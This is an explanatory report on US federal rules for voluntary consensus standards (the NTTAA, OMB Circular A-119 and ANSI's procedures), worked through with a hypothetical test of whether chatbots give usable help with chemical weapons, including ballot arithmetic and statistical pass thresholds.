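# Procedural requirements for voluntary consensus standards used in federal AI rules

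## What is a voluntary consensus standard?

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that a private body writes or adopts through an open, balanced process with due process, a way to appeal and general agreement. The standard is not binding by itself. Companies follow it because their customers ask for it or because a contract or regulation refers to it. The US National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA) generally requires federal agencies to use these private standards rather than standards they write themselves. An agency that wanted companies to test their artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities would therefore have to check early on whether a suitable private standard for such tests existed.

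### What counts as a standard

The detailed instructions to agencies are in Circular A-119, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and reviews their rules. Section 2 defines a "standard" or "technical standard" to cover rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods that people apply in common and repeatedly, together with related management practices (OMB, 2016). The definition also includes terminology, classifications, test methods, sampling procedures, data formats, labels, and specifications of dimensions, materials and performance. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. An AI company's published statement of values would thus fall outside the definition, but its written procedure for testing a model before release could qualify.

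This broad definition covers standards that do different jobs. Some only set a vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, which two international standards bodies published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system" and "AI agent", so that a company and a regulator who both use it mean the same things by them.

A test method sets out how to measure something, but not what result is good enough. One for a chatbot might measure how often it gives usable help with making a chemical weapon. The method would have to specify the prompts, the number of attempts at each, whether testers may try to trick the model past its safeguards, and who grades the answers. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get roughly the same result.

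Other standards concern how an organisation runs itself. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which the same two bodies published in 2023, a company assesses the risks of its AI systems, makes particular people responsible for them and reviews how well the arrangements work. The Auditor, a trade publication, cites the older ISO 14001, for environmental management, as an example of a standard that agencies should use instead of their own. A company can meet a management standard even if its model does badly on the chemical-weapons test.

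A pass/fail threshold sets a numerical limit. For example, it might bar companies from releasing a model that gives usable help in more than one attempt in a thousand (an invented figure). This would be a performance standard, which states the required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. A prescriptive standard would require a particular method, such as removing certain biology papers from the training data. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible.

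OMB advises agencies that vocabularies, units and test methods, if they are primarily empirical, will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. It leaves agencies to decide how much risk is acceptable, but urges them to consider consensus standards for "test methods, sampling procedures, and protocols". A federal agency writing an AI rule could therefore adopt a private body's test and set its own passing threshold.

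AI fits this division a little awkwardly, though. Deciding which prompts make a fair test of a chatbot, or what makes an answer "usable", depends much more on opinion than measuring the strength of a steel bar does, so a test method for AI may deserve more scrutiny than OMB's general remark suggests.

### Four documents that people confuse

People call all sorts of documents "standards", and the legal consequences differ a great deal.

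The process used to develop a private standard determines whether it is a consensus standard. In the 2016 revision of the Circular, OMB accepted a commenter's request to make clear that the body must have used a consensus process for the standard in question, so the body's reputation is not enough. For example, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, also publishes workshop agreements, which participants can settle without the usual committee stages, and an agency would have to look at how ISO produced each one. OMB deleted the phrase "both domestic and international" from the definition because the definition depends on the attributes of the process, not the body's location. If a standard includes patented technology, it qualifies only if the body has a clear policy under which owners license that technology on non-discriminatory terms, free or at a reasonable royalty.

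A company or a consortium can publish a specification without any such process. Anthropic, an AI developer, did so in November 2024 with the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Such a specification is still a standard under the Circular. When OMB (1998) issued the previous revision, it explained that voluntary consensus standards are a subset of standards, which also include industry and company standards. But the statutory preference does not extend to the specification, however good or widely used it is. If a consensus body later adopted the specification through its own process, its legal standing would change even if the text stayed the same.

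A government-unique standard is one that the federal government develops for its own use in regulation, purchasing or other programmes, and that private firms generally do not use unless they have to. An example would be a set of security tests that a department wrote for the chatbots it buys and that only its suppliers ran. Congress wanted agencies to rely less on government-unique standards.

Government guidance is advice, or an agency's account of how it reads the law, and on its own it does not bind the public. The best-known AI example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. The framework is not a consensus standard. NIST held workshops and took public comments, but no consensus body, meaning the group within a standards body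 whose votes decide on approval, voted on it. It also does not fit well among government-unique standards, because private companies use it without any federal requirement to do so. Some federal documents fall between the Circular's categories, and knowing who wrote a document does not settle which category applies.

### Who does what

Standards bodies run the process. Those mentioned most often in the United States include ASTM International, known for tests of materials and products; IEEE, an association of engineers; and ISO, whose members are national standards institutes. Their staff mostly manage procedure, while committees of volunteers draft the standards. Many of these volunteers work for companies that the standard will affect.

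The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private organisation that accredits US standards developers and approves their standards as American National Standards. It does not write standards itself. S. Joe Bhatia (2016), its president at the time, described it in *Revision to Federal Agency Guidance on Standardization* as the coordinator of the US voluntary standards system. Much of that coordination is clerical and runs through a regular bulletin, where ANSI announces new projects, drafts open for comment, final approvals and calls for members of consensus bodies.

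In a February 2026 notice in ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026), for example, a dental standards developer proposed to adopt an ISO standard on impression materials, unchanged, as a national standard. It named general interest, consumer and producer as its interest categories, the classes of participant by which a body judges balance. ANSI sometimes works on a larger scale. *Preparing for Quantum* (2026) explains that in November 2026, at the request of industry, ANSI was exploring a joint effort across sectors on standards for replacing encryption quickly and safely.

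ANSI's approval is useful evidence that a standard came out of a proper process, but federal policy does not use it to decide whether a standard qualifies as a voluntary consensus standard. In the 1990s, commenters asked OMB to name ANSI in the Circular as the way to identify voluntary consensus standards bodies. OMB declined, saying that the Circular supplies general principles and agencies decide whether particular organisations qualify. Accrediting standards bodies was left to the private sector. An agency can therefore accept a standard from a body that ANSI has never accredited, and it cannot delegate the decision to ANSI.

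NIST coordinates the government's work on standards. It chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy and issues guidance on testing and certification. Each agency reports to NIST by 31 December every year, explaining why it chose any government-unique standards over consensus ones, and NIST passes these explanations to OMB. NIST scientists also sit on private standards committees, often as the members who know most about measurement.

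The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and is a point of contact for the companies that make them. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. A CAISI publication is a voluntary consensus standard only if it has gone through a consensus process.

OMB writes the Circular and oversees how agencies apply it. The Circular applies to executive departments and most other federal establishments. It also covers independent regulatory commissions, except where a separate statute governs their use of standards. It does not cover Congress or the courts. Private standards bodies may ignore its criteria, and the only consequence is that their documents lose the federal preference.

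An agency needs approval from the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, to give an outside document the force of regulation by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. The office also decides when such a document is "reasonably available" to the people affected, a question that OMB expressly left to it.

The last party is the regulating agency, which holds whatever legal power exists over a product. The United States has no single AI regulator. The agency would be the Food and Drug Administration for AI in a medical device and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for a driverless car. The agency decides whether a private standard suits its purpose. Its staff may help write the standard, and under the Circular they may vote and chair committees, but their participation does not mean the agency endorses the result.

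### Showing that someone meets a standard

Showing that a product meets a standard is a separate step called conformity assessment. OMB defines it as a direct or indirect demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, certification, the assessment of management systems, and a supplier's declaration, in which a company attests to its own conformity.

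The developer could run the chemical-weapons test and declare the result, an outside laboratory could run it, or a certifier could examine the developer's records and issue a certificate. Checking whether a laboratory is competent is called accreditation, which OMB counts as part of conformity assessment. Laboratories have their own consensus standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which The Auditor offers as another example of an existing standard that agencies can use.

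OMB states no preference among these methods. Agencies are to weigh, among other things, how much confidence they need and the consequences of a failure against the expense of proving compliance. For AI, the choice of method may matter as much as the standard itself, because a self-declaration and an independent test can be based on the same standard but deserve very different degrees of trust.

### From government specifications to the NTTAA

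For much of the twentieth century, federal agencies, especially the armed forces, wrote their own specifications for what they bought. This was expensive because the government paid to write and maintain the documents, and suppliers had to make special versions of ordinary goods. In June 1994, Secretary of Defense William Perry told the armed services to use performance and commercial specifications, and to seek a waiver before using a military one.

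OMB had been pushing agencies in the same direction through Circular A-119 since the early 1980s. It later summarised the policy in the October 1993 revision as relying on voluntary standards "whenever feasible and consistent with law and regulation", and taking part in the bodies that wrote them when this served the public interest. The circular was a White House instruction to its own agencies, and a later administration could have withdrawn it.

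Congress made this policy law in section 12(d) of the NTTAA. It passed the Act in February 1996 and President Clinton signed it in March, although its title is dated 1995. Representative Constance Morella, the sponsor, told the House that the aim was to cut federal costs by having agencies use more consensus standards. Another aim was to put NIST in charge of coordination, so that agencies would stop duplicating each other's testing and certification. Agencies could still use something else where a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, but the head of the agency now had to explain why.

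OMB then rewrote the Circular in February 1998 to match the Act, adopting its terminology and setting up the reporting procedure. Some commenters feared that federal officials would dominate private committees and asked OMB to bar officials from voting or serving as chair. OMB refused because Congress had wanted agencies to participate, but it warned against undue influence. It also left "conformity assessment" undefined because many commenters objected to the draft wording, and it referred the question to NIST.

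The next revision took far longer. OMB asked for information in March 2012, published a proposal in February 2014 and issued the final text on 27 January 2016. This version defines conformity assessment, which the 1998 version did not. OMB also listed factors for agencies to weigh when they choose a standard, and asked them to review the standards cited in their regulations every three to five years. Many commenters wanted agencies to be able to use private standards for emerging technologies even where the process had not followed the traditional model exactly. OMB left that option open while maintaining what it called a "strong preference" for consensus standards over government-unique ones. Nothing in the text is specific to AI.

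No later revision of Circular A-119 had come to light by December 2026, though the evidence for this is not conclusive. In a copy of OMB's *Circulars* page from 1 May 2026, the newest entry for A-119 is from January 2016. But the page may have been out of date, since it still listed a 2023 edition of the budget instructions, which OMB normally reissues every year. The Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026), a web page dated 30 April, is better evidence that the Circular was still in use, since it provides templates for the annual reports that the department's units submit under it.

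## What do openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus require?

Section 2e of the 2016 Circular lists the five attributes that a standards body's process must have for its standards to receive the federal preference: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. OMB defined all five in fewer than 200 words and used no numbers.

The 1998 version offered even less detail. It defined consensus but only listed the other four attributes. Several commenters had asked OMB to explain what it meant by openness, balance of interest and due process, but OMB replied that the text was sufficient "at this time". For the next eighteen years, the Circular gave agencies no criteria for judging whether a committee was balanced.

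OMB proposed fuller definitions in February 2014, then softened some of them after reading the comments. The draft (Office of Management and Budget, 2014) would have required opportunities to participate "at all stages" and "full access" to other participants' views. Neither phrase was in the 1998 Circular or the final text, so standards bodies never had to comply with them. *Alternatives to LEED*, an article in the construction magazine Walls & Ceilings, presents the "full access" wording as though OMB had already adopted it.

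### Openness

OMB's 2016 definition of openness requires that interested parties have "meaningful opportunities to participate" on a "non-discriminatory basis", and that the procedures for joining and for drafting be transparent. OMB did not define "interested parties". For a test of whether a chatbot helps people make chemical weapons, the term would presumably cover the companies that build chatbots, their customers, testing firms, and chemists who can tell whether an answer is dangerous. A standards body has to tell these parties how to join, apply the same conditions to all of them, and give them a real chance to change the text.

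OMB dropped the phrase "at all stages" because many commenters thought it would be a burden. Several also said that the transparency and due process rules already met the need. OMB agreed and added a non-discrimination requirement.

The final wording seems to let a few experts write the first draft in private, provided that outsiders can still change it afterwards. But a first draft settles a lot. If five people have already decided that the chemical-weapons test will consist of 200 fixed questions, a chemist who joins later can dispute individual questions, but she will find it much harder to persuade the committee to let testers improvise instead. At some point outsiders no longer have a meaningful opportunity to change the draft, and OMB left agencies to judge where that point is.

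A consortium would clearly fail the openness requirement if its founders chose new members privately, published no criteria and released only the finished specification. Membership fees are harder to judge. A hypothetical fee of $50,000 a year that applies to everyone is arguably non-discriminatory, though few universities or campaign groups would pay it. In a separate part of the Circular, section 5a, OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and other barriers keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. An agency could therefore decide that a body with high fees meets the definition of openness and still count the fees against its standard.

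### Balance

Balance means that a wide range of parties take a real part in the work and no single interest dominates the decisions. OMB called this attribute "balance of interest" in 1998 and "balance of representation" in its 2014 draft. Several commenters saw no use in that change, and others found the draft's reference to "sectors" ambiguous. OMB then shortened the name to "balance", partly to give standards bodies some flexibility in how they determine it.

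OMB's 1998 warning against domination covered only federal officials, so the general ban was new. By 2014, some commenters argued that the main purpose of balance was to keep any single interest from controlling the decision. OMB agreed and adapted their suggested wording.

A committee can include a broad range of parties and still be dominated by one interest, or have no dominant interest but too narrow a range. If people from ten fields sit on the chemical-weapons committee, but one company supplies the chair, writes every draft and sets the deadlines, the range is broad but one interest probably dominates. If chatbot makers and large software firms each hold half the seats, neither side can outvote the other, but the range isn't broad because the committee has no chemists, consumers or independent testers.

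What counts as a single interest is less clear. If five chatbot companies hold 11 of 15 seats, they might say they are five interests because they compete for customers, but all five would gain from an easy test. An agency that cared about the purpose of the balance requirement would probably treat them as one interest, at least on how strict the test should be, and the committee would then fail the requirement.

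OMB used "should" for balance and "shall" for due process and appeals. Lawyers usually read "should" as weaker, so a body that invited consumer groups and got no reply may be in a better position than one that never set up an appeals process.

### Due process

Due process requires a standards body to have publicly available written procedures, give "adequate notice" of meetings and new projects, and allow enough time for people to study drafts and prepare objections. Participants must be able to see one another's views and objections, and the body must have a fair and impartial process for resolving disagreements.

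In the 1990s, a few commenters wanted the Circular to ensure that standards bodies gave prompt notice of new work, and one complained that it was unclear how the bodies handled public comments or who could see them. OMB answered that these were matters for the standards bodies and fell outside both the Act and the Circular. In 2016 it reversed that position and made notice and access to objections part of the definition.

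OMB did not go as far as it had proposed, though. Several commenters objected that "full access" to everyone's views would be impractical and invite micromanagement. OMB explained that it only wanted "an adequate record of proceedings" so that people could resolve objections and appeals. A body can probably satisfy this by recording each objection and the response to it, without disclosing every email between members. If two companies settled the text in private, that record will not necessarily show it.

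The definition leaves "adequate" and "sufficient" to judgement. A body would clearly fail if it sent its members a 90-page draft on Friday and closed the vote on Monday. It would also fail if it let only its own staff read the objections it collected, since the other participants could not tell whether anyone shared their concerns.

### Appeals

A standards body must offer an appeals process for the "impartial handling of procedural appeals". The 1998 Circular listed only "an appeals process", without mentioning impartiality or limiting appeals to procedural matters.

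The Circular requires an appeals process only for procedural complaints. Suppose a committee decides that a chatbot passes if it gives usable help in no more than one attempt in a thousand. A toxicologist who thinks this threshold is too lenient has no right under the Circular to appeal on that ground. She can appeal if the committee refused to read her evidence or left her out of a meeting. If she wins, the committee may have to consider her evidence properly, but it can then vote for the same threshold again.

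A standards body would fail the appeals requirement if it had no appeals procedure, or if the chair who rejected the toxicologist's evidence decided her appeal alone. OMB did not say who may appeal, by when or at what cost. The appeal also stays within the private standards system, so the toxicologist could not use it to bring her complaint to OMB or to the agency that wants to use the test.

### Consensus

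Consensus is "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". While working towards it, standards bodies must consider comments and objections through fair, impartial, open and transparent processes.

The 1998 definition of consensus was more specific. A body had to try to resolve objections, tell each objector what it had done about the objection and why, and let members of the consensus body change their votes after reading the comments. OMB had expanded the definition because a commenter worried that agencies might end up with standards that lacked true consensus. OMB removed all three duties in 2016 and did not discuss their removal when it explained its other changes.

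Due process still covers part of what they protected, since it requires a fair way to resolve conflicting views and access to other people's objections. But the Circular no longer expressly gives objectors the right to a reply with reasons. That seems a loss for outsiders, because a body that has to write down its reasons will find it harder to ignore a good objection.

In 1998, OMB also declined a commenter's request to add "the absence of sustained opposition", an idea that appears in ISO's definition, to its definition of consensus. Such wording would give a determined minority more power to hold up a standard. Without it, a standard can have consensus under the Circular while some members still oppose it.

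There is no exact threshold for "general" agreement. A vote of 51 to 49 would be hard to defend as consensus. A large majority would not be enough either if the body had not read the objections, because consensus under the Circular also depends on how the body treats dissenters.

### How ANSI turns the attributes into numbers

ANSI's *Essential Requirements* are the rules its accredited developers must follow to produce an American National Standard. The current edition, issued in January 2025 (ANSI, 2025), is far more detailed than the Circular. ANSI (2026) confirmed on 13 February that it "remains in effect without change". Accredited developers had until 9 March to return a form stating that they complied with every provision, or they risked losing their accreditation.

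ANSI's openness rules bar "undue financial barriers" and do not allow developers to reserve votes for members of any organisation. A consortium that gave votes only to its paying members would break these rules, but under the Circular it could at least argue that it offered everyone the same terms.

ANSI also sets deadlines for the start of a project. The developer files a notice, which ANSI publishes in its bulletin, and people have 30 days to respond. If somebody directly affected writes to ask for more information, the developer must reply within 30 days of that deadline. If somebody claims that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American National Standard, the two sides must meet within 90 days, before the draft can go out for public review. The outcome of the meeting does not bind the developer unless the developer agrees.

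For balance, ANSI sorts the members of a consensus body into interest categories, and developers must consider at least producers, users and general interest. No category should hold more than a third of the seats for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other standard. A 30-person body could thus have up to 10 producers when writing a safety standard and up to 15 when writing, for example, a vocabulary. A standard for testing whether an AI model helps with chemical weapons would presumably count as safety-related.

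ANSI tries to prevent some ways of evading the balance rule. Members normally belong to the category of the employer or sponsor they represent, so a consultant whom a chatbot company pays to attend would generally count as a producer. Members must disclose funding that might affect their classification. Developers may add categories, such as labour or testing laboratories, but not to avoid the balance rule, for example by splitting chatbot makers into "large producers" and "small producers" to gain extra seats.

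The balance limits are flexible. ANSI calls them the "historical" criteria, and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula. If a consensus body exceeds the limits without that approval, the developer must reach out to the missing groups, but the rules do not expressly require it to stop until they join. ANSI (2021) noted that its reviewers and auditors may ask for evidence of this outreach. ANSI forbids domination outright, but no one has to test for it unless a person or organisation with a direct interest claims in writing that it happened.

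After drafting, the public must have at least 30 days to review a change if ANSI's bulletin can print its full text, 45 days if people can promptly get the draft electronically, and 60 days otherwise. For example, Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026) announced a 45-day comment period, from 24 July to 7 September, on a draft on woodworking machine safety. Developers must also allow at least 60 days in total if an interested party in a World Trade Organization member country asks for it, with exceptions for urgent safety, health or environmental issues.

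People may have to pay to read the drafts they are commenting on. When the American Nuclear Society sought comments on two drafts in spring 2026, one of them about radiation-shielding concrete, it charged $50 for a single copy of each, according to its *Two ANS standards open for public comment* (2026). The fee would matter little to an engineering firm. It might deter a local resident who only wanted to check one paragraph, but calling it an undue barrier would be a stretch.

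ANSI's appeals rules cover several points that OMB left open. The developer must decide appeals promptly and in writing. Any fee must be fixed and reasonable, and the developer must have a procedure for requesting a waiver or reduction. Appellants must show that the developer's action or inaction harmed them. ANSI normally hears a case only after the developer's appeals process has ended. Its rules also treat whether a technical issue "was afforded due process" as a procedural question, which would help a toxicologist whose evidence the committee refused to read.

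Standards must also be maintained after approval. The usual arrangement, periodic maintenance, gives a developer five years from approval to revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard. That is a long time in AI, and ANSI can extend the deadline to at most ten years from approval. A developer can instead choose continuous maintenance, which keeps the standard always open for comments and lets the developer skip the project notice when it revises the text. Maintenance is not one of the five attributes in the Circular, but OMB tells agencies to consider it when they choose a standard.

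### A ballot worked through

ANSI requires a vote of the consensus body and gives an example of how to count it. In that example, more than half of the members must return a ballot, and abstentions count towards this quorum. At least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. A developer can ask ANSI to approve another method.

Suppose a consensus body has 30 members and 24 return ballots, including 3 abstentions. The quorum is 16, so the ballot is valid. Excluding the abstentions leaves 21 votes, and the standard needs two-thirds of them, or 14 approvals, to pass. With 13 approvals, support is about 62 per cent and the standard fails.

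The number of approvals needed depends heavily on how many people take part:

| Ballots returned (of 30) | Abstentions | Votes that count | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 24 | 3 | 21 | 14 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 | any | no quorum | cannot pass |

In the worked example, 14 people in a body of 30, slightly less than half, approve a standard. In the extreme case in the fourth row, four people could approve one. ANSI would probably question such a result, but the arithmetic alone would not prevent it.

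Turnout also changes how well the balance limits work. If all 30 members vote on a safety standard and all 10 producers oppose it, the other 20 can still pass it with exactly two-thirds. If only 21 votes count, 8 producers can block it. On a standard that isn't safety-related, 15 producers could pass a text without any other support if no more than 7 of the other 15 members voted against it, because 15 of 22 is about 68 per cent. The limits apply to seats on the consensus body, so they don't protect groups whose members fail to vote.

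Even after a passing vote, the developer must try to resolve every objection that came with comments on the proposal, including any from the 7 people who voted against it. It must write to each objector to explain what it decided and why. It must do the same for members of the public who objected during the comment period, although they have no vote. If an objector is still dissatisfied, the developer must explain the appeals process to them in writing. Comments on matters outside the proposal don't have to delay the standard, because the developer can record them and treat them as proposals for later.

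The developer then reports each unresolved objection, and its attempts to resolve it, to all members of the consensus body, who can respond, confirm their vote or change it. With 14 approvals out of 21, the standard would fail if one supporter found an objection convincing and switched sides, leaving 13 approvals. It would also fail if that person abstained, because 13 of 20 is 65 per cent.

If the first count had instead been 13 to 8, the developer might have reached 14 by changing the text to satisfy one opponent. But any substantive change has to go back to the consensus body and out for public comment again.

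The developer must finish hearing appeals before it sends ANSI the final evidence of consensus. Any remaining objections go to ANSI's Board of Standards Review. Developers with permission to approve American National Standards themselves, called Audited Designators, do not have to send the Board their unresolved objections.

ANSI has kept all three duties that OMB removed from its definition of consensus. If a standards body follows ANSI's rules, objectors still get an answer with reasons, and members still get a chance to reconsider.

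### What an agency has to accept

None of these numbers comes from federal policy. The Circular has no one-third limit, quorum or minimum comment period, and it does not require ANSI accreditation. A body could approve standards by a 60 per cent vote and still qualify if an agency was satisfied that the vote showed general agreement and that the body had treated objections fairly.

Following ANSI's rules is a good way to satisfy OMB's. In a webinar about the 2014 draft, according to the Essential Patent Blog, ANSI said that a body that complied with the *Essential Requirements* would also comply with the Circular, but that the reverse was not always true. ANSI has an interest in that conclusion, but the Circular's final text mostly supports it. One of the small gaps is that the Circular requires procedures to be publicly available, while ANSI's rules guarantee access only to people with a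 direct and material interest. Most developers could close this gap by putting their procedures online.

Agencies have judged for themselves whether standards have the attributes that OMB Circular A-119 lists. In a 2012 study, the Department of Energy looked at two systems for rating green buildings, LEED 2009 and Green Globes 2010. LEED had not gone through ANSI's approval process, and supporters of the two systems had argued over how much that process mattered. According to Green Building Law Update's *Why You Care About the Revision to OMB Circular A-119* (2014), the department found that both systems had all five attributes.

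A federal body can also run such a process itself. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards*, last updated in July 2025, which make ANSI's *Essential Requirements* the final authority on any question of procedure. The laboratory uses a canvass, in which the developer sends the draft to a list of interested people and organisations for a vote instead of relying on a standing committee. The government could therefore turn one of its own AI tests into a voluntary consensus standard if it let outsiders vote on the text and accepted that they might reject it.

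It is less clear how an agency should treat a body that falls slightly short on one of the five attributes. Section 2e reads like a checklist, with a body needing all five to qualify. But in section 5a OMB tells agencies to consider "the extent to which" a body reflected the attributes when it prepared the standard, which implies that they are a matter of degree. One way to reconcile the two is to use section 2e to decide whether the legal preference applies, and section 5a to decide how much confidence the standard deserves. On that reading, a body with no appeals process would not qualify for the preference, but an agency could still give it credit for an open and balanced committee.

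## When must a federal agency use a consensus standard?

Under section 12(d)(1) of the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, "all Federal agencies and departments shall use" technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted, as a means of carrying out objectives that the agencies determine. The requirement therefore applies only to the technical means of meeting those objectives.

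The Act does not require an agency to regulate AI, and a rule that only made companies report accidents might not need a technical standard. If a rule does need one, such as a test of whether a chatbot helps people make chemical weapons, the agency considers under the Act and section 5 of Circular A-119 whether a suitable consensus standard exists, whether it can lawfully use that standard, and whether doing so would be practical.

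### Finding a standard

Under section 12(d)(2), agencies must consult consensus standards bodies, and must take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. If staff don't know what standards are in progress, OMB suggests a public request for information, though they can also contact the relevant bodies directly. If an agency proposes its own standard because it found no consensus standard, it should invite the public to name any it missed.

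If a consensus body is still drafting a practical standard but is likely to finish it in time, OMB tells the agency to join the committee, or at least follow its work, rather than write its own standard. The agency judges what counts as "in time".

In its report for fiscal year 2025, the Department of Commerce describes NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST writes with public input and intends to submit for formal standardisation to the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. One of them covers the testing and evaluation of AI, but it is a general framework and does not focus on specific methods. An agency that needed a chemical-weapons test would have little reason to wait for the finished standard, which would probably not supply the prompts or the grading rules. The case for waiting would be much stronger if the agency only wanted companies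 to run an orderly testing programme.

### When a standard is unlawful or impractical

Even if a consensus standard exists, the Act lets an agency use something else when compliance would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical".

The simpler case is a standard that conflicts with the law. The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025), which NIST prepares for OMB, reproduces an example from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Reese's Law requires warnings on packages of button batteries. The commission's staff compared 14 documents and found that none met the law's labelling requirements on its own. The commission therefore wrote a new labelling rule, drawing on several of the documents. For products that contain the batteries, it adopted a private safety standard, UL 4200A.

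An agency can mix sources like this because OMB defines "use" broadly. An agency uses a standard when it includes the standard "in whole, in part, or by reference" in a regulation, a purchase or another activity that serves its mission. For example, it could take the prompts and sampling procedure from a consensus standard for chatbots and leave out the pass mark. The definition also prevents an agency from avoiding the duty by putting its own test into a grant programme instead of a regulation.

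OMB's definition of "impractical" is even broader. It includes cases in which the consensus standard would not serve the agency's needs, would be infeasible, inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient, or would "impose more burdens, or be less useful, than the use of another standard". Under that wording, an agency may decline to use a workable consensus standard if another standard would work better, and OMB leaves that determination to the agency.

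This exception is narrower than it could look, because the agency must find that one of these conditions applies and, if it prefers a government-unique standard, explain why. Having already written its own test would not fit the definition, but a committee test that doesn't let testers try to trick the model probably would. A company that dislikes the rule can challenge the agency's reasons in court, which gives the agency some incentive to choose reasons it can defend.

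### Can an agency use a specification written by an AI laboratory?

If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets the agency use a suitable private standard from any source, write its own, or use another government standard. The agency may also ask standards bodies to develop one, or run a development process itself based on the five attributes of a consensus process in section 2e.

This matters for AI because tests of dangerous abilities often come from the companies that build the models. If one company publishes a protocol for the chemical-weapons test, three competitors adopt it, and no consensus body has produced anything comparable, an agency could propose a rule that requires this protocol.

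The protocol could still be an option if a consensus standard existed but was impractical. OMB asks agencies in that position to consider other standards before they use a government-unique one. The alternative must meet the agency's needs, deliver good technical and economic results, and be in wide use in the market. The meaning of "wide use" is unclear when only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Four users might be most of the market, but they might also have chosen the same test because it is easy.

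The laboratories' protocol gets no statutory preference, however. The agency would breach the Act if it passed over a practical consensus standard, but if it passed over the protocol and wrote its own test, it would normally only have to list the protocol among the alternatives it had identified.

The Act and the Circular do not quite match on this point. The exception in the Act covers any standard that a consensus body has not developed or adopted, so it treats a laboratory's protocol and a government-written test alike. An agency that chooses either one over a consensus standard must send OMB an explanation. But OMB's reporting instructions only cover government-unique standards:

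| What the agency uses | Position of consensus standards | What the agency has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus standard | One exists and is practical | Names it, and any alternatives it identified, in the rulemaking notice |
| Government-unique standard | One exists but is unlawful or impractical to use | Gives reasons in the notice and in the annual report |
| Government-unique standard | The agency found none | States this in the final rule, with no entry in the annual report |
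| Laboratory's protocol | One exists but is unlawful or impractical to use | Owes OMB reasons under the Act, but the annual report doesn't ask for them |

An agency can also let companies comply with a rule based on a consensus standard by meeting another suitable standard, and OMB recommends that agencies consider doing so. A company could then keep using the laboratories' protocol after a consensus body had published its own test. Companies might choose whichever test is easier to pass, so the agency would have to check that the two are about equally strict.

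An agency would need more time to run its own process than to adopt a ready-made protocol, but the result would not count as government-unique if the process had all five attributes. OMB also encourages agencies to work with bodies that lack some of them, so federal staff could help a laboratory consortium improve its protocol without treating the consortium as a consensus body.

### What the agency weighs

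Section 5a of OMB's Circular lists the factors an agency should consider, case by case, before it uses any standard, but does not assign them weights.

Many of the factors concern how well the standard would work, including whether it fits the statute, how much it protects public health and safety, and whether the agency could enforce it. OMB warns that a standard's wording "may contain too much detail as well as too little". A chemical-weapons test that printed all 200 of its questions would contain too much, because a company could train its model to refuse exactly those questions, while an instruction to "test thoroughly" would be too vague to enforce. The agency also considers how knowledge and technology have changed since the standard was last revised, which will count heavily against an old AI standard.

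The agency also compares the costs and benefits of the other available standards and of writing its own. It considers whether small and medium-sized firms could comply, and how widely other agencies, state and local governments, and the market already use the standard, since a shared test spares companies from proving the same thing several times.

The agency then considers how fully the standards body showed the five attributes, whether fees or other barriers kept people from participating, whether affected people can obtain the text, and how the body maintains the standard. It should also consider the body's patent policy.

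Trade law gives international standards extra weight. A World Trade Organization agreement obliges the United States to base its technical regulations on relevant international standards, including those close to completion, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement covers products but not services, so it is unclear how far it would apply to an online chatbot.

These factors can conflict. For example, an agency might have to choose between a three-year-old consensus test with fixed questions and a protocol that a few laboratories wrote last month and that lets testers improvise. The process factors favour the older test, while effectiveness and changes in technology favour the newer one. If the agency found that the fixed questions missed serious failures, it could call the consensus test impractical and use the protocol. If the two tests worked about equally well,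 the Act would favour the consensus test, even if the agency's engineers preferred the protocol.

### Measurements and judgements

OMB doesn't explain why primarily empirical test methods need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors, but the reason is fairly clear. Other people can repeat a measurement and find a committee's errors, so it matters less who sat on the committee. A limit on acceptable risk can't be checked this way, because it settles how much danger the public will bear and how much companies will spend to reduce it. A committee full of companies has an obvious interest in where that limit is set. Section 5j of the Circular leaves such choices to the agency.

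The Consumer Product Safety Commission used this kind of authority over bunk beds in 2000. It explains in its report in Reczek that an ASTM standard already existed, but the commission's rules went beyond it to better protect children from becoming trapped.

A test method for AI contains both kinds of material. The invented limit from earlier was one usable answer about chemical weapons in a thousand attempts. A model that gives usable answers at exactly that rate has a chance of 0.999 to the power *n* of producing none in *n* independent attempts, and this chance drops below 5 per cent at 2,995 attempts. So if a model produces no usable answer in 2,995 attempts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below the limit. Five laboratories and five toxicologists would get the same number, and an agency could check it in a few minutes.

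The committee also had to choose the 95 per cent, which is a judgement. A model that gives usable help once in 2,000 attempts is twice as safe as the limit requires, yet it would get through 2,995 attempts without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time, and its developer would reasonably complain. The committee might respond by allowing up to three usable answers, roughly the rate that the limit permits, but then a model twice as dangerous as the limit allows would pass about 15 per cent of the time. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to fail the safer model or pass the more dangerous one, and that decision affects public safety as directly as the limit does.

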